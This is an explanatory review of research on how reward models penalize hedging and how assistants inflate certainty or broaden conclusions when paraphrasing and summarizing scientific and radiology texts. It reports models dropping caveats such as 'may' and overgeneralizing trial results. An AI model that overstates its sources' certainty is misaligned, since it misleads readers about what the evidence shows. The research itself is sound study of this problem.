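| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above plain wrong answer (range over four benchmarks) | Loss of accuracy when the right answer has a hedge |
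|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

A reward model that followed the proposed order would score close to 100% in the middle column. Only one of the twenty results, the Allen Institute's model on the general-knowledge questions, is above 50%. So in nearly every case, the reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge.

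The last column shows how much less often a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one when the right answer is hedged. The average drop is about 22.6 percentage points. In school mathematics, the top-ranked model scored a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

The three Skywork models favored directness largely regardless of whether they could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues looked separately at questions the models got wrong and found that the models still gave the plain version of the right answer the higher score in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Part of the preference could still be reasonable, since it makes sense for a reward model that can identify the right answer to score the direct version higher.

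The OpenAssistant model behind the well-known 2024 scores has the smallest loss in the table, but it had less accuracy to lose. On one set of mathematics problems, it picked the right answer 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The newer models are much better at recognizing right answers, and their accuracy falls more when those answers are hedged.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

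A biased reward model matters only if training passes the bias on to the assistant. In the standard setup, training looks for the assistant π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the assistant as it was before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new assistant's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the reference model, even when moving further would increase the reward.

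This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The trained probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, substitute it into the objective, which becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* gives the highest possible value. Direct preference optimization aims at the same solution without a separate reward model.

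Suppose that before preference training, an assistant writes "X may reduce relapse" half the time and "X reduces relapse" the other half. If the unhedged version's reward is higher by 2β, training multiplies the odds of the hedged version by exp(−2), or about 0.135. The odds fall from 1:1 to 0.135:1, so the assistant now hedges 0.135/1.135 of the time, or about 12%.

This calculation includes no length limit, so the assistant would drop "may" as often from a thousand-word summary as from a ten-word one. It could also change "suggests" to "shows", which saves no words.

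Even a weak preference among the judges could remove most hedges. If they picked the plain version 55% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula would give it a reward advantage of about 0.2. If β is 0.1, for example, that advantage equals 2β, enough to cut the hedge from 50% of sentences to 12%. The small size of the preference in the data is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, although the data don't show how much of that preference was due to the hedges themselves.

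The assistant's earlier habits matter as well. This table shows how often it would keep the hedge after training:

| Hedge kept before training | Plain version ahead by β | Ahead by 2β | Ahead by 4β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 90% | 77% | 55% | 14% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% | 64% |

If preference training modestly favors confident prose, an assistant that almost always copied the source's hedges beforehand would drop few of them, while one that was about equally likely to keep or drop each hedge would drop most of them.

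Real training only approximates this solution. Developers stop before reaching it, and a reward model scores a whole answer, so a single "may" is only one of many things that affect the score. The formula shows that a small bias could produce a strong habit, but only tests of actual assistants can show whether this happened.

*Relying on the Unreliable* compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after preference training. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, while the preference-trained version used more strengtheners than hedges. The paper also found this reversal between Llama 2 base models and their chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Only the GPT-3 comparison separates the two stages, and those models are now several generations old.

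Preference training increased strengtheners even though neither the judges nor the reward model favored them, probably because of the prompts. Forty of the 49 prompts included an instruction to express how certain or uncertain the model was, which discouraged plain answers. That left strengtheners and hedges, and the reward model scored strengtheners 2.68 points higher. In ordinary use, where plain statements are allowed, the same bias should mostly produce sentences like "X reduces relapse" and only rarely "X definitely reduces relapse".

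Leng and colleagues compared two more recent pairs of models before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before the training and clustered near the top afterward.

Some of that confidence was justified. In the paper's results for Llama 3 8B, standard preference training reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral 7B, it rose in some comparisons and fell in others. Accuracy often rose too, which justifies more confidence in the answers. But being more accurate at answering questions doesn't justify removing a researcher's "may" from a summary.

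Hosking and colleagues found another sign that training passes the bias on. Llama 2 13B, which was trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models they tested whose texts got similar quality scores. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in many other ways. Fein and colleagues, who have the most up-to-date measurements of reward models, did not test whether assistants pick up the biases. Comparing how successive checkpoints of one model report the same sources would be a better test for lost caveats.

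### Answering a question and reporting a claim

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions. When an assistant writes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 42", it is expressing its own uncertainty, and it would do better to work out the sum. The caveats in a summary of a paper report the researchers' uncertainty, so the assistant's own knowledge is irrelevant.

Preference training could teach an assistant to stop writing "I'm not sure" when it answers a question but still write "the researchers suspect" when it summarizes a source. The reward r(x, y) depends on the request x as well as the answer y, so a reward model can penalize a hedge in reply to a quiz question and reward the same hedge when the request contains a source that has it. The reward model would learn this difference from judges who carefully check summaries against their sources.

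The separation may not be so clean. The judges in the study by Hosking and colleagues checked poorly, especially when the text was assertive. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high numerical confidence scores, even though such scores were probably rare in their training data, so a bias toward confidence can spread to unfamiliar forms.

Fein and colleagues also found the bias against hedging on more varied requests than their quiz questions. They removed most of the penalty for hedging from the reward models, then looked at requests where the altered and original models preferred different responses. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated the altered models' choices as more uncertain. The test doesn't show what happens when a response reports a source.

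A direct test would need two versions of a source, one with "X may reduce relapse" and the other with "X reduces relapse". A reward model would score a hedged summary and a plain summary of each. Let L₁ be the plain summary's lead when the source has the hedge, and L₂ its lead when the source doesn't. Then

taste for confidence = (L₁ + L₂)/2

sensitivity to the source = (L₂ − L₁)/2

The taste for confidence is the advantage plain wording has whatever the source contains, and the sensitivity to the source is the advantage of matching the source. L₁ is the taste for confidence minus the sensitivity to the source, so the reward model favors dropping the hedge only when the taste for confidence is larger.

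Suppose L₁ is −1 and L₂ is 3. The taste for confidence is then 1 and the sensitivity to the source is 2. This reward model has a clear bias toward plain wording, but it would still teach an assistant to keep the "may". If L₁ were 1 instead, the taste would be 2 and the sensitivity 1, and training would teach the assistant to drop it. Question-answering studies give evidence only about the taste, so they can't show which case is closer to the truth. None of the studies described here ran this test, though several of the reward models are public and the test would take little effort.

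### Assistants that add caveats

Chat assistants give many warnings, which is strange if training rewards confident prose. For example, anyone who has asked one about a headache has probably been told to see a doctor.

Part of the explanation is that a hedge limits the certainty or scope of a claim, while a warning such as "Consult a doctor" only advises the reader what to do. An assistant could summarize the small trial as "X reduces relapse. Talk to your doctor before changing treatment." That summary adds a warning but omits all three caveats. Judges might well reward both changes, since dropping the caveats makes the text clearer and adding the warning makes it sound responsible.

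In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of wording in five open models. To test the warnings, they asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. Sometimes the user claimed to be a physician or a pharmacology researcher. These claims did not make warnings less common, even though an expert presumably needs them less.

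Sadi and colleagues asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with a key detail missing, without prompting them to express doubt. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers with no hedge ranged from 61% to 83% across the models. When a question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they guessed instead and were wrong, they hedged 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to clear questions, a difference that chance could explain.

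This comes close to measuring over-hedging, which seems to be rarely measured. The 11.1% is probably an upper limit on needless hedges in this test, because some of those right answers were lucky guesses that deserved a hedge. A better measure is the share of hedged answers that were wrong, which was 64% here, so "I think" was usually a fair warning. The models hedged too little, at least on these questions.

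Several features of the study limit that conclusion. The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges. The study counted answers with "I think" or "might" as hedged, but not those with only "likely" or "generally", so the share with any kind of hedge was higher. The two raters also agreed only moderately on this category at first (0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect), then perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored it again.

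Other studies support this, though not uniformly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues (2025) that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, six of nine models used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but two of the smaller ones leaned toward hedges, so preference training apparently doesn't push every assistant equally far toward confident prose.

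If an assistant hedged its own answers too much and carried that habit into summaries, it should add "may" to claims that the source stated without a hedge. Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. So either those models did not over-hedge their own answers, or the habit did not carry over to summaries. The second possibility would also weaken the preference-training explanation.

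### A trained taste for brevity

Preference training could also remove caveats without any bias against doubt. If judges or reward models favor short answers, the assistant will learn to write short summaries, which have less room for caveats. Training would then be the original cause, but the caveats would disappear for lack of room.

For years the known problem was the opposite one, that reward models favored long answers. Fein and colleagues found that some developers have now overcorrected. They used Llama 3.1 8B to produce right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with an average length of 171 and 184 words. Then they had it expand the right solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. A reward model that ignored length would pick the right solution over the wrong one equally often in both forms:

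| Reward model | Right solution picked, short form | Right solution picked, long form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model strongly favored long solutions, while the four newer ones penalized them. But on the more varied responses in RewardBench 2, Skywork-Llama-8B still gave somewhat higher scores to longer ones, with a correlation of 0.27, so the penalty doesn't apply to long responses in general. The newer models may penalize padding more than length, and a caveat counts as padding only if the reader doesn't need it.

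A penalty for length is unlikely to fully explain the penalty for hedges, because the OpenAssistant model favored long solutions by a wide margin and still penalized hedged answers. For the newer models, both the hedge itself and the added length could contribute, since "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds seven words and nearly triples the length of a short answer.

Training that rewards brevity should affect summaries differently from training that rewards confidence. An assistant trained to be brief should drop long caveats first, as with any shortage of room, and restore them when a user asks for more detail, whereas one trained to sound confident should still drop "may" in the longer version. Comparing an assistant's summaries before and after preference training would therefore be misleading unless the summaries were the same length, because a learned preference for brevity alone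 could make the later ones lose more caveats. Asking for a rewrite as long as the original should remove most of the pressure to be brief, but not any learned preference for confidence.

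## What happens when the text is not shortened

If models drop caveats only for lack of room, they should keep a caveat like "may" when they reword a sentence without shortening it. If they drop it anyway, something else must contribute, such as preference training or a habit learned from human writing, though this test can't identify which.

Belem and colleagues ran a similar test between March and May 2026. They gave five assistants single sentences to reword and checked whether each new sentence expressed the same certainty as the old one.

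### One sentence in, one sentence out

The sources were 397 findings from scientific papers, with an average length of 29 words, and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a hedge or similar wording. The models paraphrased every finding and sentence. They also rewrote each scientific finding as a New York Times journalist might and simplified each radiology sentence for a patient.

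Every task required a single sentence but set no word limit, so the instructions didn't force any model to cut, though a model could still write something shorter.

The prompt for scientific paraphrases also included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. A model that can't repeat "suggests that" has to use a substitute, which may express a little more or less doubt. This could explain why certainty changed often, but not why it would go up more than down. The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction, which may be one reason that certainty changed less often there.

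GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each source or its rewrite was more certain. The two were labelled "Text A" and "Text B", and the model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If the two answers differed only in strength, the weaker one counted, and if they favored different texts, the pair counted as inconsistent.

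Belem and colleagues validated the judge by having 129 people each rate 20 pairs from a set of 240. These people agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore at least as reliable as one human reader, though that is a modest standard when readers disagree this much.

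The judge also sometimes found changes that weren't there. In a trial of an earlier version with three possible answers, it spotted 99 of 100 rewrites that were deliberately less certain and 91 of 100 that were deliberately more certain. But on 100 pairs written to express equal certainty, it picked one text as more certain in 13 cases, and in 9 of those it picked the rewrite. Some of the changes it found in the main experiment are therefore probably errors, perhaps with a slight bias towards judging the rewrite more certain.

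### How often certainty changed

The first two columns of figures show how many rewrites changed certainty in either direction. The last two show inflation and deflation, averaged over the two tasks in each field:

| Model | Scientific paraphrases changed | News rewrites changed | Science: inflated / deflated | Radiology: inflated / deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 19.0% / 21.9% | 14.4% / 4.8% |
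| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 37.5% / 24.2% | 16.0% / 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 42.9% / 24.8% | 15.5% / 10.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 33.4% / 17.0% | 16.1% / 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 33.5% / 33.1% | 12.3% / 19.9% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen inflated certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they deflated it in both science and radiology. GPT-5.4-nano was roughly balanced in science but inflated three times as often as it deflated in radiology. Llama was balanced in science and deflated more often in radiology.

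Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which the judge found one text "clearly" more certain, the share of changed news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still clearly raised certainty 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they clearly lowered it.

A second measure gave similar results, except for Llama. The researchers trained an older kind of classifier on the human certainty ratings that Wührl and colleagues had collected. It scores each sentence separately, and it found changes in certainty in 25% to 36% of scientific paraphrases. By this measure, Llama inflated certainty in 21.7% of its scientific paraphrases and deflated it in 11.6%. In radiology paraphrases, it inflated certainty in 11.8% and deflated it in only 1.2%. The classifier is less sensitive than the main judge, especially to increases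 in certainty, so it isn't clearly right about Llama, but whether Llama is an exception may depend on which measure is used.

### Room to rise and room to fall

Rewrites could also come out more certain on average because of which source sentences were used. A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, so random changes in wording will tend to make it more certain. The reverse is true of a sentence that states a fact outright. If a collection has many hedged sentences, random changes will look like inflated certainty.

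To check this, Belem and colleagues sorted the sources by how certain they sounded and compared a low-certainty group with a high-certainty group of the same size. If these limits alone explained the lean, models should inflate the low group about as often as they deflate the high group. In science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano inflated 50% to 75% of the low group, while the models deflated 20% to 50% of the high group. In radiology, the models inflated 25% to 30% of the low group and generally deflated fewer than 16% of the high group. Llama again differed, deflating the high group at least as often as it inflated the low group.

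Claude and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the scientific findings that already sounded confident. In one case, researchers wrote "We show" that a single meal had a lasting effect, and Gemini's paraphrase began "Our analysis proves". The source had no hedge to cut and the new wording saved no space, which suggests that the models tend to use strong wording for reasons other than lack of room.

### Holding the length constant

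The models were free to write shorter sentences, so shortening could still have caused some of the inflation. Belem and colleagues looked into this in two steps.

A regression predicted whether a rewrite inflated certainty, based on its change in length from the source, its similarity in meaning to the source, the model and the task. Shorter rewrites inflated certainty more often, with a coefficient of −0.96 for length. The news task had a coefficient of 0.74, so asking for a news sentence was associated with more inflation even after accounting for length.

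If the change in length is measured as a fraction of the source's length, the ratio of the two coefficients (0.74/0.96) means that a rewrite would have to be about 77% shorter than its source to have the same effect as the news task. A 29-word finding would have to shrink to about seven words.

Even this may overstate the effect of length. Deleting "may" makes a sentence shorter and more certain, so brevity and certainty would be correlated even if no model were short of room. The regression can't distinguish a model that drops a hedge to save space from one that drops it for another reason and produces shorter text as a result.

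In the second step, the researchers used no regression and kept only rewrites whose length was within one word of the source's. Inflation was still common among these, with several models inflating about 45% to 55% of their news rewrites. The average for news rewrites of any length, across all five models, was 39.7%.

A defender of the compression explanation could point out that two sentences of equal length may use their words differently. A news sentence often opens with "Researchers have found that", which takes up space a caveat might have used. One of the published examples is a good test of this reply. These are the openings of a scientific finding about treating amputation wounds, and of the five news rewrites of it:

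| Version | Length of sentence | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 22 words | "These studies provide evidence that" |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 19 words | "The studies provide evidence that" |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 words | "Scientists have discovered that" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16 words | "Researchers have discovered that" |
| Qwen3 8B | 21 words | "Researchers have discovered that" |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 words | "Researchers have found that" |

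Three of the models that dropped "provide evidence" had room for it but used that room for other words. GPT-5.4-nano kept the phrase in a shorter sentence than any of theirs. Qwen's sentence is almost as long as the source and includes seven words that aren't in it, "offering new hope for advanced healing therapies". Llama's sentence is longer than the source.

The matched-length results rule out shortening as the only cause of certainty inflation, though the regression suggests that it probably has some effect. The matched-length results also provide little evidence about long caveats, because a rewrite that drops "in adults under 40" and adds nothing would be four words shorter and so wouldn't be in the matched set.

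### The direction depends on the model and the task

All five models had already been trained as assistants, so the length analysis can't separate the effects of preference training from habits learned earlier. But the direction of the changes varied a good deal between models and tasks, even in the matched set, whereas a single, general preference for confident prose should change the text in the same direction everywhere.

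The variation is easier to see in a further comparison, in which Belem and colleagues tested larger models from three of the families. The deflation figures here are the total rate of change minus the rate of inflation:

| Model | News rewrites: inflated / deflated | Radiology paraphrases: inflated / deflated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% / 21.1% | 20.8% / 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% / 24.4% | 9.8% / 1.3% |
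| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% / 31.0% | 16.2% / 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% / 25.2% | 19.9% / 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% / 26.7% | 11.4% / 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% / 24.0% | 17.4% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% / 26.7% | 14.8% / 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% / 19.6% | 15.5% / 3.1% |

Larger Claude models inflated news rewrites less often, but size made no consistent difference across families. GPT-5.4 deflated news rewrites twice as often as it inflated them, and in radiology it inflated nearly six times as often as it deflated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite pattern, leaning up in news and down in radiology. (The judge is itself a GPT-5.4 model, which might affect the comparison between families.)

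This is hard to explain with the simplest version of the preference-training explanation, in which judges like confident prose and models become more confident about everything. A more careful version can explain it, since a reward model may favor different tones for different tasks. Conventions learned from human news stories and medical reports could also shift certainty in different directions, although human-written news versions of the same findings changed certainty less often than any of the five main models did.

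### Rewriting the rewrite

Repeated rewriting can also separate lack of room from other causes. Suppose a model cuts a 30-word sentence to fit a 20-word limit. If it then rewrites its own 20-word sentence under the same limit, it doesn't need to cut anything. If caveats keep disappearing in further rewrites while the length stays the same, something other than lack of room must be removing them.

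When a text changes without being shortened, the cause need not be a taste for confidence, because models also make mistakes that accumulate. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small open models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One example, translated through Thai, began as a 25-word sentence about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds it was still 25 words long, but it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion.

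The loss also appeared when the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles without translating them. Although the models were told to preserve the full meaning, the share of facts that matched the original was still falling after 100 rounds. Mohamed and colleagues didn't measure certainty or length, but their results show that establishing a bias toward confidence requires knowing the direction of the change, not just that it continues.

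Suppose, for example, that half the sentences in a collection have a hedge. In each round, a model randomly drops the hedge from 10% of the sentences that have one and adds a hedge to 10% of those that don't, so its errors favor neither direction. After one round, 5% of all the sentences are more certain than their originals and 5% are less certain. After five rounds, both figures are about 17%.

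Suppose the model adds hedges to only 2% of the unhedged sentences in each round. Inflation then rises from 5% after one round to about 20% after five, while deflation rises only from 1% to 4%. Random errors should therefore raise both inflation and deflation, while a bias toward confidence should mainly raise inflation.

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original source. In radiology, the results suggested a bias toward certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the source after one round and 40% after five. The share that had become less certain stayed nearly flat for all the models, and below 15% for all but Llama. Sentences that had become more certain than the source usually stayed that way, while those that had become less certain were more likely to switch to being more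 certain than the source.

Certainty often increased gradually. In one example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) first became "may be present" and then "are present", which is only one word shorter.

The later rounds had a much weaker effect than the first, however. If Claude had inflated 20% of the remaining sentences in every round, the total after five rounds would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Going from 20% to 40% over the last four rounds required inflating only about 7% of the remaining sentences each time, ignoring any that switched back. A much weaker bias after the first round would therefore still have produced most of the inflation seen over five rounds of radiology paraphrasing.

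In science, inflation and deflation both rose sharply in the first round and then leveled off. A fixed length limit would produce this pattern, but so could a bias, because a model is unlikely to change a sentence much further once it is in the favored style. The number of sentences that changed also leveled off, but some of the changes may have become larger, because the judge's scores were higher overall after five rounds than after one.

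One suggested reason for the difference between the fields is that radiology has more hedges to lose, but the difference per sentence is probably small. Belem and colleagues counted 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words in the radiology sources and 1.54 in the scientific ones, but radiology sentences are much shorter. The reports average about 11 words per sentence, so if the selected sentences were of typical length, they had about 0.54 markers each, compared with 0.45 for the scientific findings. Even that difference is partly because half of the radiology sentences were chosen for their hedges.

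A larger gap in the argument is that it requires length to stay constant from round to round, and Belem and colleagues don't report how long the sentences were in each round. They do report that the sentences stayed close to the source in meaning, so the text probably didn't drift off topic. But a sentence can get shorter and keep its meaning, and the prompt limited only the number of sentences.

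Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) did track length in similar chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They found that length had weaker attractors (states that texts tend to move toward over many rewrites) than toxicity did. This suggests that rewriting doesn't pull texts strongly toward one length, but it doesn't show that the radiology sentences stayed the same length. The data and code from the radiology experiment are public, so someone could check by counting the words.

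### Random errors and systematic ones

Another way to tell random errors from a bias is to change the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words in proportion to their probability. At 0, it always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding).

Lowering the temperature should reduce random errors and strengthen a bias. If a model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "may be" 40%, it will write "is" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at 0.

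Less random decoding preserved more facts but increased certainty distortion. Mohamed and colleagues found that lower temperatures preserved more facts when Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles into French and back. At temperatures near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1 it kept falling. Stricter translation prompts also helped. In the single-rewrite experiment, Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the additional changes overstated certainty.

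The studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that factual errors in long chains are largely accidental, while many models assign the highest probability to inflated wording. A model could have learned those probabilities at any stage of training, from pretraining on web text to the last round of preference training.

### Whole abstracts

Belem and colleagues also tested complete texts, including 500 academic abstracts averaging 246 words. The same five models rewrote each abstract at about its original length and, separately, summarized it in one sentence. For each claim that appeared in both the source and the output, the judge compared how certainly the two texts stated it.

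The models changed certainty in 15% to 25% of these claims, a lower rate than for single scientific sentences, but the changes favored inflation far more strongly. Inflation was 3.1 times as common as deflation for GPT-5.4-nano and 11.3 times as common for Claude Haiku 4.5, with the other models in between. In complete radiology findings, the models changed certainty in only 2% to 5% of sentences, and the ratio of inflation to deflation ranged from 0.9 to 4.6.

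These two tasks could have tested compression directly, because each abstract had both a full-length rewrite and a one-sentence summary. If lack of room were the main cause, the one-sentence summaries should have inflated a much larger share of their claims. But the main results combine the two tasks. Each claim counts equally, and a full-length rewrite contains many more claims than a single sentence, so the combined figures probably mostly describe texts that were not much shorter than their sources.

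The large ratios also come from a less well-tested judge. It has to match claims across two long texts before comparing their certainty, and it could make matching errors that don't arise with single sentences. For example, if a rewrite moves "these results are preliminary" to a different sentence, the judge might miss the caveat and count the claim as inflated.

No human study has checked how well this version of the judge works. For the radiology reports, the researchers tested it on 160 sentence pairs with a known intended change in certainty, but they also used those pairs to improve its instructions. They had no comparable set for the abstracts, where the ratios were highest.

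## Habits learned from human writing

Models raised certainty even when they kept a sentence at its original length, so lack of room can't be the only cause. But that doesn't show that preference training is responsible, because models could have learned confident wording from human writing before that training began.

Much of the text that base models learn from reports other people's claims, as in press releases, abstracts and news stories about studies. If those writers often turn "may reduce" into "reduces", a model that predicts text well will produce the confident wording too. Supervised fine-tuning can teach the same habit if the example summaries leave out caveats. In both cases, training causes the model to drop caveats, even though nobody chose a confident answer over a hedged one.

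Belem and colleagues list imitation as one of several possible causes. They note that science journalists often remove hedges, while radiologists have established phrases for different degrees of doubt and researchers treat hedging as a norm of their discipline. Imitation could therefore explain why certainty changed more often in news rewrites than in radiology. It explains the direction of the changes less well. A model that had absorbed radiologists' habits should keep their hedges, yet four of the five main models raised the certainty of radiology sentences more often than they lowered it.

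### The same findings in human-written news

The scientific findings in that experiment came from SPICED, a dataset that pairs sentences from papers with news sentences about the same findings, so Belem and colleagues could also run their judge on what journalists had written. The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the five models' news rewrites.

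The journalists inflated at most 23.9% of the findings, because that figure counts both inflations and deflations. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inflated about twice that share (49.6% and 48.6%). GPT-5.4 inflated 15.1%, which could be more or less than the journalists did.

This isn't a controlled comparison, as the researchers point out. The models received one sentence and had to return one sentence. A journalist probably had the whole paper, perhaps a press release and an interview, and an editor with goals besides fidelity. Some of these differences would make journalists look worse than they were, since a reporter could put the doubt in the next sentence, which the judge never saw. Others would make them look better, since a reporter could copy the paper's wording.

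The choice of sentences may also have favored the journalists. The experiment used only pairs that people had rated at least 4 out of 5 for describing the same finding. If raters gave lower scores to news sentences that overstated a result, this filter removed some of the worst human exaggerations. The models' rewrites were not filtered this way. The judge is also less well tested on journalists' sentences, because the people who validated it compared scientific findings with model-written text. Earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues suggests that the media inflate around 30% of findings, which is more than this judge found for changes in both directions combined.

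If the gap is real, copying the average journalist can't explain all of the models' changes, though a model could imitate journalists without matching their average. The prompt named *The New York Times* and asked for a sentence "suitable for publication", and Claude and Gemini often responded with stock phrases such as "Scientists have discovered". People told to imitate a newspaper might exaggerate its style too. A fair test would give human writers the same sentences and instructions.

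The effects of imitation and preference training could also combine. Under the formula for preference training given earlier, an assistant that starts at the journalists' rate of 24% would reach 46% if the confident version earned β more reward, and 70% if it earned 2β more. These rates are close to the range for the models. The match is partly luck, because the real figures include deflation, but the calculation shows that a moderate preference acting on a human habit could produce a gap of this size.

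Plain paraphrases of scientific findings often changed certainty too, which news conventions don't explain. Belem and colleagues suggest that models may reuse familiar phrasing for general claims they saw in pretraining, which they can't do for an observation about one patient's chest. SPICED dates from 2022, so the models may well have seen both the papers and the news stories in training. Researchers could test the explanation with findings published after a model's training ended.

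### Expert summaries and model summaries

The largest comparison of model summaries with human ones concerns scope limits. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. They checked whether each text had at least one broad conclusion, meaning a generic claim, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. To check the coding, a third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, far higher than in most studies of certainty, probably because readers can see tense and missing quantities in the grammar.

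Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. These are the shares for the models' summaries of the same abstracts, after a simple request to summarize:

| Model | Group | Summaries with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Older | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | Older | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40% |
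| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41% |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46% |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Newer | 89% |

Peters and Chin-Yee calculate a rate of overgeneralization by subtracting the 20% rate found in the abstracts. For the three models that overgeneralized most (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3), the result ranged from 26% to 73% across three prompts. One of those prompts asked for accuracy, but it increased overgeneralization.

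In one case, a trial found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe option for young people with the disease, and left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Many of the broad claims still contained "suggests" or "may", so a summary could drop limits on scope but keep its hedges. These rates therefore don't measure how often summaries overstated certainty.

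Newer models mostly did worse. The two Llama models are the fairest comparison because they are the same size and ran at the same temperature. The rate was 51% for the older model and 89% for the newer one. Peters and Chin-Yee treat Claude as an exception because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in a statistical model. But in the raw counts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a broad conclusion to 22 summaries and removed one from only 2, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

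Imitation in its simplest form doesn't easily explain the rise, because human writing about science probably didn't change enough between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3. A change in the later stages of training seems more likely, though it could have been in the example answers, the preferences, or both.

Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

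Odds are the ratio of summaries with a broad conclusion to summaries without one. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, five times the odds would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice as often. The fivefold figure is an average, and the models differed widely. The odds were about 2 times the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers ran it at a fixed temperature, and about 29 times for DeepSeek. Claude, which had the lowest rates for abstracts, was not in this comparison.

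The experts who wrote the *Journal Watch* summaries didn't broaden conclusions significantly more than the original articles did. So summarizing a long paper doesn't force a writer to overgeneralize, which counts against the compression explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the summaries were. Peters and Chin-Yee adapted their prompt because *Journal Watch* summaries always have a title, but they don't mention matching the summaries for length.

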